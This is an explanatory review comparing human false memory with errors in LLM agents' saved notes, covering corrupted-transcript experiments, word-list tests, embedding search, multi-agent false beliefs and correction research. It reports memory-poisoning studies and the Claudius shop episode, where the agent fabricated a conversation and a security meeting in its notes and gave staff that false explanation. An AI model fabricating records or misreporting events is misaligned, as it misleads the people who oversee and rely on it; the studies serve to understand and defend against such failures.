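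The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each simulated day contained about 130,000 tokens of conversation, roughly what an American reads or hears in a day. Most of it came from LongMemEval, a public set of chat histories with questions about what the users said. Every night, the model read the day's transcript and its existing notes, then updated the notes. The notes could hold 19,500 tokens after the first night and 117,000 after the tenth. Zou based this limit on how much people recall of their days. When the notes grew too long, a program deleted details, starting with the items the model had rated least important.

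Before each rewrite, Zou altered 5, 10, 20 or 40 percent of the messages in the transcript. In some runs, the altered messages contained plausible wrong details. Claude Opus 5.5 itself wrote many of these, for example by turning a question about which state produces the most peaches into one about cherries. A program also replaced some messages with ones the same speaker had sent on an earlier day. In other runs, Zou replaced half of the selected messages with passages from *Moby-Dick* and scattered words from the novel through the other half.

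Zou built three ten-day histories and ran every condition once on each. After the last night, the agent answered 84 questions per history using only its notes.

### Wrong details and random text

The table shows the share of questions the agent answered correctly, averaged over the three histories.

| Messages altered | Plausible wrong details | Random text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 5% | 76% | 78% |
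| 10% | 71% | 77% |
| 20% | 69% | 70% |
| 40% | 60% | 76% |

When Zou compared runs on the same history, wrong details in 40 percent of messages lowered recall by an average of 17 points. The drop at 20 percent was no larger than the variation between histories. Random text had no consistent effect at any level.

The agent recognised the random text and left it out. In the one such run that Zou checked, the notes contained 112 remarks that something in the transcript was corrupted and no text from *Moby-Dick*, although nothing in the instructions mentioned corruption. The notes from a run with wrong details contained one such remark. The comparison slightly favours the random text, because a message with stray words scattered through it still contains its original words.

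Many answers appeared in more than one message, so the agent could sometimes have found the right answer in an unaltered message. For 67 questions at the 40 percent level, Zou had put wrong details into some of the messages containing the answer but left at least one intact. The agent answered 40 percent of these correctly, compared with 75 percent when the whole transcript was clean. In the runs with random text, it answered 79 percent of 57 such questions correctly. It evidently used the intact messages when the altered ones were gibberish, but often failed to when the altered ones were plausible.

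These questions account for much of the damage. Across the three histories there were 252 questions, so a drop of 17 points means about 43 lost answers, and

$67 \times (0.75 - 0.40) \approx 23$

of those were answers that the transcript still contained in correct form. The agent may have had almost no basis for choosing between the two versions. If it would have remembered a fact 75 percent of the time and then picked a version at random, it would have been right 37.5 percent of the time, which is close to the actual figure. But this is only a rough comparison, since some answers appeared more than twice and an altered message could have kept the answer and changed something else.

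Most of the loss in accuracy happened overnight. Zou asked each question in the evening, when the agent could still read that day's transcript, and again the next morning, when it had only its notes. Accuracy fell overnight by 8 points when the transcript was clean and by 21 points when 40 percent of messages contained wrong details. Some loss is normal even when the transcript is correct, because rewriting introduces errors. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) sorts these errors into omissions, altered details and inventions, and gives the example of a note that recorded the wrong period.

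The instructions for the rewrite may have helped false details get into the notes. They required the model to keep whatever was surprising or new, and to keep the newer version when something had changed, so a false detail that appeared after the true one would look like an update. The model also had to fill the available space with specifics such as names and numbers. Zou used the same instructions in every run with a rewrite, so the experiment can't show how much they mattered. The order of the material may matter too. Zhang and colleagues, who studied agents that lost the ability to solve puzzles, found that the same records produced notably different notes when the agent processed them in a different order or grouping.

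Distorted transcripts did not make the agent better at new tasks either. Each history contained 12 facts that the user revealed only indirectly, such as never having more than about 15 minutes at a time. An agent that had learned this should split a long job into short steps. On tasks unlike the original conversations, the agent acted on 53 percent of these facts after clean rewrites and 36 to 44 percent after distorted ones. The results varied widely, so Zou concludes only that distortion did not help.

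Other models might give different results. Zou points out that a model that failed to recognise random text might store it, which would then harm recall as the wrong details did. The wrong details were also a hard case because they appeared to be things the user or the assistant had said, and because the model that had to notice them had written many of them, which could have made them seem unusually natural to it. In ordinary use, many false claims come from a web page or a manual, and the transcript shows their source. Few real transcripts contain errors in 40 percent of their messages, and when only 5 percent of messages had errors, recall did not fall at all.

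A source label would have helped little here. One of Zou's example notes names the session in which the user mentioned a sister's wedding. If the altered transcript had given the wrong wedding date in that session, the label would still have been correct.

### False notes about things a model knows

A false note has less influence when the model can already answer the question correctly. In *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents*, Sakib and Das (2026) placed false information in the memory of agents that answered multiple-choice questions about machine learning, cybersecurity and networking. Overall, 7.8 percent of 1,064 answers changed. Phi3-14B, a small open-weight model, accounted for about two thirds of the changes and changed 34.5 percent of its cybersecurity answers. GPT-5.4 Mini changed 0.9 percent of its machine learning answers and none in the other two fields.

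Without the false information, GPT-5.4 Mini answered at least 98 percent of the questions in each field correctly, while Phi3-14B managed only 60 percent in cybersecurity. Zou's questions, by contrast, were about individual users' lives, which no model could have learned about in training. The same is true of the version of a program on one company's server. Even a very capable model has no knowledge of its own to check "4.2" against, so its resistance to false notes about textbook facts is little evidence of how it would treat this one.

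### Words that were never on the list

On the eleventh day, Zou gave the agent the lists of related words, a test called the Deese–Roediger–McDermott (DRM) task. After studying a list with words such as "bed", "rest", "awake", "tired" and "dream", many people wrongly claim that "sleep" was on it. According to *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm*, four or five related words are enough to produce the error, which can last for weeks or months. Warning people beforehand makes the error less common but doesn't eliminate it.

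*Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes* describes a common explanation, in which reading the listed words also activates "sleep" in memory and people then fail to work out where the word came from. In effect, they mistake a word they thought of for one they read, which is an error of reality monitoring.

Zou had to write new lists because in trial runs the model could name the words missing from the classic ones, presumably because it had read about them in training. With the new lists, the agent never accepted a missing word, but that result depends on its notes containing the actual words. Zou's size limit removed details but never a whole item. An agent with much less room might save only "a list of words about sleep", and a later session might reasonably guess that "sleep" was on the list.

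Other models have also done well when the list was in their context window. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) tested Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 12 lists and found that the larger ones did not make the human error. People accepted the missing words 70 percent of the time in the study it used for comparison. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, reported that GPT-4.1 recognised every word it had studied but accepted 11.4 percent of the missing related words. They consider this similar to the human effect. But the model also accepted 5.3 percent of other new words, and two smaller models rejected every missing related word, so the resemblance is weak.

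But having the record in the context window doesn't prevent every false memory. In another experiment by Cao and colleagues, GPT-4.1 studied a list of 980 pairs, each linking an invented object to an invented location, and then judged whether particular pairs had been on the list. The false pairs recombined objects and locations that it had seen. The table compares results for objects and locations that appeared in only one pair with results for those that appeared in 20, and includes $d'$ and $c$ calculated from the averages. A lower $c$ means a stronger tendency to say that a pair was on the list.

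| Pairs per object and location | Real pairs accepted | False pairs accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 16.9% | 2.84 | −0.46 |
| 20 | 98.8% | 52.5% | 2.19 | −1.16 |

The model hardly ever missed a real pair, but it accepted more than half of the false ones when their parts were very familiar. It also accepted more false pairs as the conversation grew longer. An agent with notes on many servers might connect a version number to the wrong server, even when every note is correct and in its context window. Newer models may be less prone to this. Zou's agent answered 96 to 100 percent of questions correctly on a version of the task that paired people with places.

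### Searching notes by meaning

Zou's agent read all its notes at the start of each day. An agent with too many notes to read in full has to search them, and many systems search by meaning. A program converts each note into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then looks for the notes whose embeddings are closest to the query's.

This kind of search can produce the word-list error. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) converted the words of 24 classic lists into embeddings. They counted a word as "remembered" if it was close enough to the rest of the list, and set the threshold so that no unrelated word would pass. The related word missing from each list passed for 58.3 percent of the lists, compared with about 55 percent for people.

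The same team's *The Price of Meaning* (2026) offers a proof of why adjusting the threshold doesn't help. Suppose the program gives each word $x$ a score $s(x)$, calculated as a weighted sum of the numbers in its embedding, and accepts the word if the score is at least $\tau$. If the embedding of the missing word $c$ is a weighted average of the embeddings of the listed words $x_i$, with weights $a_i$ that are never negative and add up to 1, then

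$s(c) = \sum_i a_i\, s(x_i) \ge \tau$

An average can't be lower than the lowest number in it, so any threshold that accepts all the listed words also accepts the missing one. In practice, the missing word is only approximately an average of the others, but the proof still holds if the listed words pass the threshold by a wide enough margin.

The close match with the human figure is probably a coincidence. The 58.3 percent represents 14 of 24 lists, so one list more or less would change the result by about 4 points. A different system for searching by meaning accepted the missing word for only 5 of the 24 lists. The team also has a financial interest in the company Dynamis Labs.

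When Ray Barman and colleagues put the lists in a language model's context window instead, the model made no errors. They explain that it could check the exact words, whereas people have no separate record of the list to consult. The table summarizes these results.

| Who or what was tested | Accepted the missing related word | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 55% | Ray Barman and colleagues |
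| People | 70% | *Strong Memory, Weak Control* |
| Claude Opus 5.5, using notes | 0% | Zou |
| GPT-4.1, list in context | 11.4% | Cao and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, list in context | 0% | Cao and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 7B, list in context | 0% | Ray Barman and colleagues |
| Two systems that search by meaning | 58.3% and 20.8% | Ray Barman and colleagues |
| Keyword search | 0% | Ray Barman and colleagues |

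For most agents, a mistaken match would do less harm than these percentages suggest, because the search returns the note's text. An agent looking for one server's version might get a note about another server, but it could notice the mistake by reading the note. It would repeat the human error only if it treated a close match as proof that it had encountered something before.

### False beliefs in groups of agents

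Agents that work together can pass false details to one another. Two studies from 2026 compare this with the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory. The name comes from the widespread belief that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s.

In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) had 13 models answer multiple-choice questions alone and again after other agents had argued for a wrong answer. The second time, each model answered either straight after the discussion or later, with only a summary of it. GPT-5 abandoned 27 percent of its correct answers straight after the discussion but 3 percent with only the summary. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 53 and 49 percent, and for Llama 3.1 8B they were 62 and 85 percent. The usual decrease more likely happened because the summaries left out some of the persuasive arguments and the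 better models went back to what they had learned in training. Xu and colleagues attribute it to memory decay, but a saved summary doesn't decay.

In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) grouped one agent that promoted an invented claim with five that had no instruction to favour it. All six kept private notes and added articles to a shared collection of web pages, which they could search. When asked directly, without the notes or web pages, the ten models tested accepted at most 9 percent of the claims. After ten rounds, the share of the five agents that accepted a claim ranged from 34 to 96 percent, depending on the model and which agents could exchange messages.

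In a further test with two small models, the promoter stopped taking part after the fifth round, and acceptance changed by less than one percentage point over the next five rounds. But the promoter's articles stayed online and the other agents kept their notes, so either could have sustained the belief. The claims were about things that don't exist, and none of the original web pages mentioned them. An agent that searched for evidence would have found articles supporting the claim and little or nothing against it.

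### Looking for the original

Psychologists never settled whether misinformation overwrites a memory, but a researcher can check whether it has overwritten an agent's notes by opening the files. The table applies the three explanations from the human debate to an agent that answers 4.2 when its notes should contain 3.9.

| Explanation | What the files would contain |
|---|---|
| The false detail replaced the true one | 3.9 in an earlier version of the notes, only 4.2 in the current version |
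| Both survived, but the agent used the false one | 3.9 and 4.2 in the current notes |
| The agent never stored the true detail | 3.9 in the transcript, but in no version of the notes |

An agent's errors may have different explanations. Zou's overall figures don't separate the three, but the code and data are public, so someone could sort the wrong answers by explanation.

The files also help in comparing the causes of human and model errors. People in misinformation experiments may have partly forgotten the event when they encounter the false detail. When the true and false versions of a detail appeared on the same day, Claude Opus 5.5 had both in its context window, so it had not forgotten the true one when it wrote the false one into its notes. When they appeared on different days, the model could get the earlier version only from its notes, which is somewhat closer to the human case.

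Opening the transcript settles the matter only if the transcript is accurate. Zou altered the transcripts, so a reader would find a question about cherries and perhaps no mention of the peaches. Zou could identify the changes because the original conversations still existed.

The instructions for the nightly rewrite told the model that the day's transcript would be gone by morning. If a developer actually deletes the transcripts and keeps only the latest notes, a note that gives the version as 4.2 fits both the first and third explanations.

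## Errors that people and models produce themselves

Zou planted the false details that ended up in the agent's notes, but in the server example the agent made up version 4.2 itself. People also come to believe things they have made up, sometimes even when they knew at the time that they were guessing.

### Answers invented for an interviewer

In 1998, Jennifer Ackil and Maria Zaragoza showed nine minutes of a film to college students and to children aged six to ten. They then asked questions about it, including some about things that had not happened. One group had to answer every question and guess when in doubt, while a control group answered only when certain. Later the researchers asked everyone whether they remembered particular details from the film or from the interview. Some people who had been forced to invent an answer remembered seeing the invented detail in the film. Psychologists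 call this the forced confabulation effect. It was considerably smaller in the college students than in the children.

In experiments that Zaragoza and colleagues published in 2001, the interviewer either acknowledged an invented answer with a neutral "OK" or confirmed that it was correct. A week later, people who had heard a confirmation had more false memories of their inventions and were more confident in them.

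People can even come to remember an entire event they invented. Quin Chrobak and Zaragoza showed people a film in which a camp counsellor loses her balance and falls. They told some of them, falsely, that a prank had caused the fall, and made them say who had played it and how. After one week these people showed little sign of false memories, but after eight weeks they remembered the prank as part of the film. Chrobak and Zaragoza suggest that people are more likely to accept an invention if it explains something they really saw. As with leading questions, having to picture the event to answer probably also makes it seem like something they saw.

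*Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues, 2023) combined 25 results from 12 studies with 1,387 people. The average effect on false memories was $g$ = 0.61, with a 95 percent interval from 0.21 to 1.00. That figure is hard to interpret because it mixes two comparisons. Sixteen results compared forced inventions with a control condition, averaging 0.87. The other nine compared forced inventions with voluntary ones, averaging −0.36, which means that voluntary inventions produced more false memories.

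In experiments by Kathy Pezdek and colleagues, people watched a film of a carjacking and then answered questions, some of which had no true answer, such as what logo was on the suspect's plain shirt. One group had to answer every question, while the other could say "I don't know". When the researchers repeated the questions later and let everyone decline, people who had volunteered an invented answer were more likely to give it again than people who had been forced to invent one. Volunteering may have strengthened the false memory. But people who can decline a question probably answer only when something seems right to them, so they may have half believed their answers from the start.

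Riesthuis and colleagues urge caution because the effect was reliable only in experiments that compared different questions answered by the same people. In experiments that compared separate groups, the effect was 0.32, with an interval that includes zero. However, half of the 18 results from separate groups were the comparisons with voluntary inventions, which would lower that average even if forced invention had a strong effect. A more serious problem is that a question about a logo implies that there was one, so some of the false memories may come from the interviewer's misinformation instead of the person's own answer.

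The agent in the server example resembles Pezdek's volunteers more than Ackil and Zaragoza's witnesses, because it wasn't forced to write down a version number and could have written that it didn't know.

### Imagined childhood events

People can become more confident that something happened to them just by imagining it. In *Imagination inflation* (Garry, Manning and Loftus, 1996), 38 people rated how likely it was that each of 40 events had happened to them as children. Two weeks later, they imagined some of these events, such as running through the house, tripping and breaking a window with a hand. The experimenter then pretended to have lost the original questionnaires and asked them to fill in new ones.

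Confidence that the broken window had really happened rose for 24 percent of those who had imagined it, compared with 12 percent of those who had not. About 19 people imagined each event, so this difference amounts to only two or three people. The researchers found a difference in the same direction for all eight events they tested, which is more persuasive.

Pezdek and Rebecca Eddy objected in 2001 that people who give an unusually low confidence rating tend to give a higher one the next time, whatever they do in between. This regression to the mean probably explains why confidence also rose for some people who had imagined nothing, but it doesn't by itself explain why more ratings rose after imagining. A higher rating also doesn't show that someone has a memory of the event, because they can decide that they probably broke a window without remembering it.

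### How earlier mistakes lead to new ones

A language model's earlier output stays in its context window and affects what it writes next, although the model can't form a false memory of something it made up, as a witness does.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a task so simple that most errors would reflect lapses in carrying it out. The prompt contained a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total.

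If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and the steps don't affect one another, its chance of completing $t$ steps without a mistake is $p^t$. That chance falls to one half after

$H = \dfrac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$

steps, which is 69 steps for a model that is right 99 percent of the time. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, was almost always right on the first step, yet it had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 steps. Its accuracy on each step was falling as the task went on.

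The conversation was also getting longer, which can reduce accuracy even if it contains no mistakes. To separate the effect of length from that of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied how many were wrong, and measured accuracy on the hundredth turn. When the history contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Accuracy fell as the number of errors in the history rose, and increasing model size did not remove this effect.

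The team counted a step as correct if the model added the next number correctly, even if its previous total was wrong. The decline therefore consists of new mistakes in looking up or adding numbers, not old mistakes carried forward.

A simplified calculation shows how such an effect can feed on itself. Suppose that a model's error rate is $e_0$ when its history is clean and rises by $k$ times the share of earlier steps that were wrong, $f$. In the long run the share of wrong steps equals the error rate, so

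$f = e_0 + kf, \qquad f = \dfrac{e_0}{1 - k}$

With invented values of 2 percent for $e_0$ and 0.5 for $k$, the model eventually makes errors in 4 percent of steps. If $k$ is 0.8, it makes errors in 10 percent.

Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on did not show the effect. Their accuracy on the hundredth turn stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. These models write out their reasoning before each answer, and developers trained them to do so with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that this training may have made the models aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation of the text. The second is that the program removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models did not refer back to their previous answers in their new reasoning. Asking an ordinary model to reason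 step by step did not remove the effect.

Similar problems may occur in realistic work. The team read records of failed runs that other researchers had annotated, and judged that about 20, 33 and 48 percent of the failures on three agent benchmarks resembled this pattern. These estimates are rough because in realistic tasks it is often debatable which step was the mistake and what caused it.

### Failed attempts at hard problems

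Reasoning gives less protection when the context contains a complete but wrong solution. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on up to eight tasks in mathematics, science, programming and puzzles. Each model attempted the problems with nothing else in its context, then again after reading one or two failed solutions, with instructions to check them first. The team used only problems that good open-weight models solved some of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models on 21 problems from the 2025 HMMT, a mathematics tournament, with 16 attempts at each problem.

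| Model | No earlier attempt | One failed attempt | Two failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% | 64.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 41.4% |

The open-weight models typically lost 10 to 20 percentage points. The team tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro only on the four mathematics sets, and neither lost more than about 6 points on any of them. Extra text alone can't explain the drops, because correct solutions in the context generally improved results.

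The failed solutions came from the three open-weight models that did best on each task, so most models were reading other models' mistakes. In a separate test, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answer, and its accuracy gradually declined. When it instead solved each problem several times from scratch and the team took the most common answer, accuracy rose steadily.

Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24, to find out what the models took from the failed attempts. A computer can represent each attempt as a tree of numbers and operations, and count how many changes turn one tree into another. For example, the failed attempt (8 − 2) × (5 + 1) makes 36, but changing the plus sign to a minus gives a correct solution. The models' new attempts were closer in structure to the failed ones when the models had read them than when they had not.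 Staying close to a failed attempt can lead to a solution, as in this example, but models that do so are less likely to find solutions with a different structure.

### Imitating an error and believing it

A model can imitate an error without believing it. It imitates an error when reading the error makes the model more likely to produce similar ones, as when an agent misreads a fourth log file because its context contains three earlier misreadings. It believes an error, in the limited sense that matters for an agent, when it gives the specific claim a high probability and acts on it. For example, an agent might pick an update for version 4.2 because its notes wrongly list that version as installed.

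The running-total experiment measured something close to imitation, since its scoring ignored whether the model relied on an earlier wrong total. Some of the failed solutions influenced models in a similar way. Even when told that the attempt was wrong, most models did worse on most tasks than they did with no attempt to read. GPT-OSS-20B did badly even in the runs where it had itself concluded that the attempt was incorrect. Evidently, a model can reject a solution and still follow its structure. The Nemotron models mostly recovered once they had identified the error, so rejecting an error helps some models more than others.

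Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, came closer to measuring belief. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a town. In a second turn, the model saw either its first answer or "xx" in its place. It also received advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100 percent. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. The model then gave a final answer. The table shows how often the final answer differed from the first, over 2,000 questions in each condition. The figure for blank advice with the answer hidden is calculated from the reported averages.

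| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | About 12% | 0% |
| Agreed | Near 0% | 0% |
| Disagreed | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

Seeing its own answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The answer contained no new evidence, since the model had just produced it from the same question. When the answer was hidden and the advice was blank, the model's confidence almost exactly matched what the evidence justified.

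Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model was just copying the visible answer. They used an easier question, which of two numbers was even, and in some runs replaced the model's correct answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the planted wrong answer 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent for its own correct answers, so it was checking the answer against the question. A visible answer could still have more influence when the model can't easily check it, as with the latitude of an obscure town or the version of a program on a server.

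Sticking to a visible answer also had an advantage, because without it the model gave far too much weight to disagreement. If $p$ is its confidence in its first answer and $a$ is the adviser's accuracy, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the first answer is right after the adviser disagrees:

$\dfrac{p}{1 - p} \times \dfrac{1 - a}{a}$

If a model is 80 percent confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees, the odds that the model is right are 4 × 0.43, or about 1.7 to 1. That is a 63 percent chance, so the model should keep its answer. In general, it should switch only when its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. But when Gemma's first answer was hidden and the adviser was 70 percent accurate, Gemma switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above 96 percent. Even when the adviser was right half the time, and so gave no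 information, Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below 77 percent. Showing Gemma its first answer partly offset this tendency to switch too often.

GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept visible answers more often than hidden ones. These models are all old, and the answers appeared in the model's own turn of the same conversation. An agent usually receives its notes as tool output, and models often fail to recognise their own words, so a saved guess might influence it less.

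In practice, it matters whether a model is imitating an error or believes it. Imitation depends on the mistaken text being in the context window, so starting a new session that loads only short notes would remove most of the imitation. A belief can pass to the next session in a single line. If a model guesses the version number and writes "Server runs version 4.2", the next session can act on that guess because the note doesn't look like a mistake.

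### Inventions in two working agents

In 2025, Anthropic let a version of its model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. According to the company's account, *Project Vend*, on March 31 Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment. When an employee pointed out that no such person worked there, Claudius replied with irritation. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model can't do that, it tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team.

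Claudius's notes then described a meeting with the security team that never took place. In the notes, someone at the meeting told Claudius that it had been modified, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was a person. Claudius gave this explanation to the staff and went back to running the shop normally. Anthropic could not fully explain why the episode began or how it ended.

Claudius's invented meeting explained events that had really happened, much as the invented prank explained the counsellor's fall. The two cases are similar only in outcome. Chrobak and Zaragoza's participants took weeks to accept their inventions, while Claudius was using its own the same day. The Claudius episode is also a single case, and nobody has rerun it without the false note to see what difference the note made.

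The second case comes from Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, which describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro played the video game *Pokémon Blue* using software by an independent developer. In the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake, the guard wants tea, an item that doesn't exist in the original. Gemini became convinced at several points that it needed the tea and spent many hours looking for it.

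This false belief was partly a source error, because the fact was true of a different game that Gemini had presumably read about in training. The report also describes a more general problem it calls context poisoning. False information about the state of the game got into the agent's goals and summaries and could take a very long time to remove. Meanwhile, the agent pursued impossible or irrelevant goals. Hours of searching for the tea turned up nothing, but a failed search is only weak evidence that an item doesn't exist when there are always more places to look. An agent that tries to install an update for the wrong version would probably learn of its mistake sooner.

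### How often models guess

The number of invented claims that reach an agent's notes depends on how often the model guesses when it doesn't know. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of 3,000 questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The questions cover business, law, health, software and other fields, and a model may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

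$h = \dfrac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$

The rate covers only questions that the model did not answer correctly. Lucky guesses count as correct answers, so the rate slightly understates how often a model guesses.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. In autumn 2026, out of every 100 questions that a model could not answer correctly, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 4. If agents built on the two models each saved the answers they gave to 100 such questions, the first would have about 15 times as many false notes as the second.

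A model that knows more can still produce more false notes. The test also has a net score, $N$, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With $N$ and $h$ written as fractions, the share of correct answers is

$A = \dfrac{N + h}{1 + h}$

and the share of wrong answers is $h(1 - A)$. The table applies this to two models, using rates that the company published in October.

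| Model | Net score | Hallucination rate | Correct, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 48 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 54 | 11% | 59 | 5 | 37 |

Claude Opus 5.5 answers about six more questions correctly but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. Some users might prefer that in a single conversation. Wrong answers do more harm when an agent saves them, because later sessions may rely on them repeatedly, whereas a gap in the notes gives the agent a reason to look the answer up.

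These rates are for models answering public factual questions from memory. An agent can often search or run a command instead of guessing, as the one in the server example could have done. How often it does so depends on its instructions as well as its model. For instance, a note template that requires a version number would put even a cautious model in the position of Ackil and Zaragoza's witnesses, who had to answer whether or not they knew.

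## What corrections, warnings and source labels achieve

Even a cautious model will sometimes save a false claim, and someone may later discover the mistake. Psychologists have studied a similar situation by giving people a claim, retracting it and measuring how much it still influences them.

### Retracted claims that still influence people

In 1994, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had students read a series of messages about a warehouse fire that might have started with a short circuit in a closet. Some students read that the closet had contained carelessly stored flammable materials, and later read a correction saying it had been empty. A control group learned from the start that the closet was empty. Both groups remembered the report about equally well, but the students who had read the retracted claim relied on it more when they explained the fire. Psychologists call this the continued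 influence effect.

*I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers. For each of six questions about the fire, participants divided ten points among four possible answers, one of which fitted the retracted claim. People who had read the claim gave the answers that fitted it an average of 21.7 of the 60 points, while the control group gave them 15.8. An even split would have given them 15. The difference between the groups was 0.69 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.08 to 1.29), less than half of the 1.52 in the original experiment.

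A correction can also introduce the idea it denies. Connor Desai and Reimers (2019), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, told their control group that a closet "reportedly" containing paint and gas cylinders had been empty. According to Laurent and colleagues, who review this work, the control group mentioned the flammable materials as often as people who had read the claim as fact before it was corrected. The experiment can't show whether the denial gave the control group the idea or the correction worked completely in the other group.

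*Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* compares two accounts of why people still rely on retracted claims. In the first, the claim and its correction compete in memory, and people sometimes retrieve only the claim. In the second, people build a mental model of what happened, and a retraction leaves a gap in it. Learning that the closet was empty doesn't explain the fire, so people keep using the retracted explanation. The second account fits Johnson and Seifert's finding that a correction works better when it offers another cause, such as arson. It also helps explain why people who remember the correction can still rely on the claim.

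Advance warnings reduce the continued influence effect without removing it. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010), in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, found that describing the effect in detail helped more than a general reminder that people don't always check facts before publishing them.

### The average effect of a correction

In 2023, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín published a meta-analysis of corrections to misinformation about science, with 205 results from 60,861 participants. They later fixed coding errors, and the corrected version has 245 results from 75 reports. In that version, they concluded that attempts to debunk such misinformation were unsuccessful on average, with an effect of $d$ = 0.11 (95 percent interval −0.04 to 0.26).

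This doesn't mean that corrections fail to change beliefs. Suppose that someone's belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 100, is $B_0$ before they read misinformation, $B_1$ afterwards and $B_2$ after a correction. The correction effect is $B_1 - B_2$, and the persistence effect is $B_2 - B_0$. Chan and Albarracín gave persistence a negative sign and averaged the two kinds of result. For one person with both measurements, that gives

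$\dfrac{(B_1 - B_2) - (B_2 - B_0)}{2} = \dfrac{B_0 + B_1}{2} - B_2$

This average is zero when the correction undoes exactly half of the rise in belief. If belief rises from 20 to 60 and the correction lowers it to 40, the correction has removed 20 points of the rise and left 20, which cancel out in the average.

Butler, DeGutis and colleagues argue in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) that combining the correction and persistence effects produced a misleading null result. In *Meaningless Means #4* (2025), Simmons separated them and found a correction effect of 0.48 and a persistence effect of 0.39. Chan and Albarracín, in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), put the correction effect at 0.39, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.50. The two correction estimates differ because they come from different statistical models. Corrections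 therefore reduce belief in false claims about science, but they often leave a substantial part of it.

Chan and Albarracín defend the combined score on the grounds that only 28 percent of the experiments measured both effects, and that debunking should mean eliminating a misconception. They also point out that the combined results show less sign of publication bias. This last argument is weak because unsuccessful corrections seem to be missing from one set of results and findings of weak persistence from the other, so the two biases could cancel out in the combined results. The missing unsuccessful corrections also suggest that the correction effect of 0.39 may be too high. Simmons advises against relying on any of these averages because the studies differ so much.

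### Warnings after misinformation

Warnings can also help people who have already encountered a false detail about an event. Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, combined 155 results from 25 papers in which some or all misled participants received a warning just before the memory test. They measured the misinformation effect as an odds ratio:

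$OR = \dfrac{\text{odds of a correct answer in the control group}}{\text{odds of a correct answer in the misled group}}$

An odds ratio of 1 means the misinformation had no effect. In direct comparisons, warnings lowered the ratio from 3.40 to 1.47 for remembering the original details and from 4.84 to 2.10 for accepting the false ones. If 80 percent of a control group remembered a detail, then at these average ratios 54 percent of misled people would remember it without a warning and 73 percent with one.

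Blank and Launay describe this as cutting the effect to 43 percent of its original size, a figure they got by dividing one odds ratio by the other. But even a perfect warning would leave an odds ratio of 1, which is 29 percent of 3.40. On a logarithmic scale, where no effect is 0, about 31 percent of the effect on original details and 47 percent of the effect on false details remained.

The warnings ranged from general notices that a report might contain errors to statements of exactly which detail was false. Across studies, a warning's specificity made no reliable difference to how well it worked, once the researchers excluded one study with unusually large effects. Discrediting the source of the misinformation made no reliable difference either. Warnings worked better in the three studies where experimenters explained why they had misled people, but three studies are too few to settle the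 matter.

A warning given just before a test can't change what people stored earlier, so its success is evidence that many misled people could still retrieve the original detail. For an agent whose only note is false, a warning would help only if it led the agent to look elsewhere, for example by querying the server.

### Checking and labelling a claim before saving it

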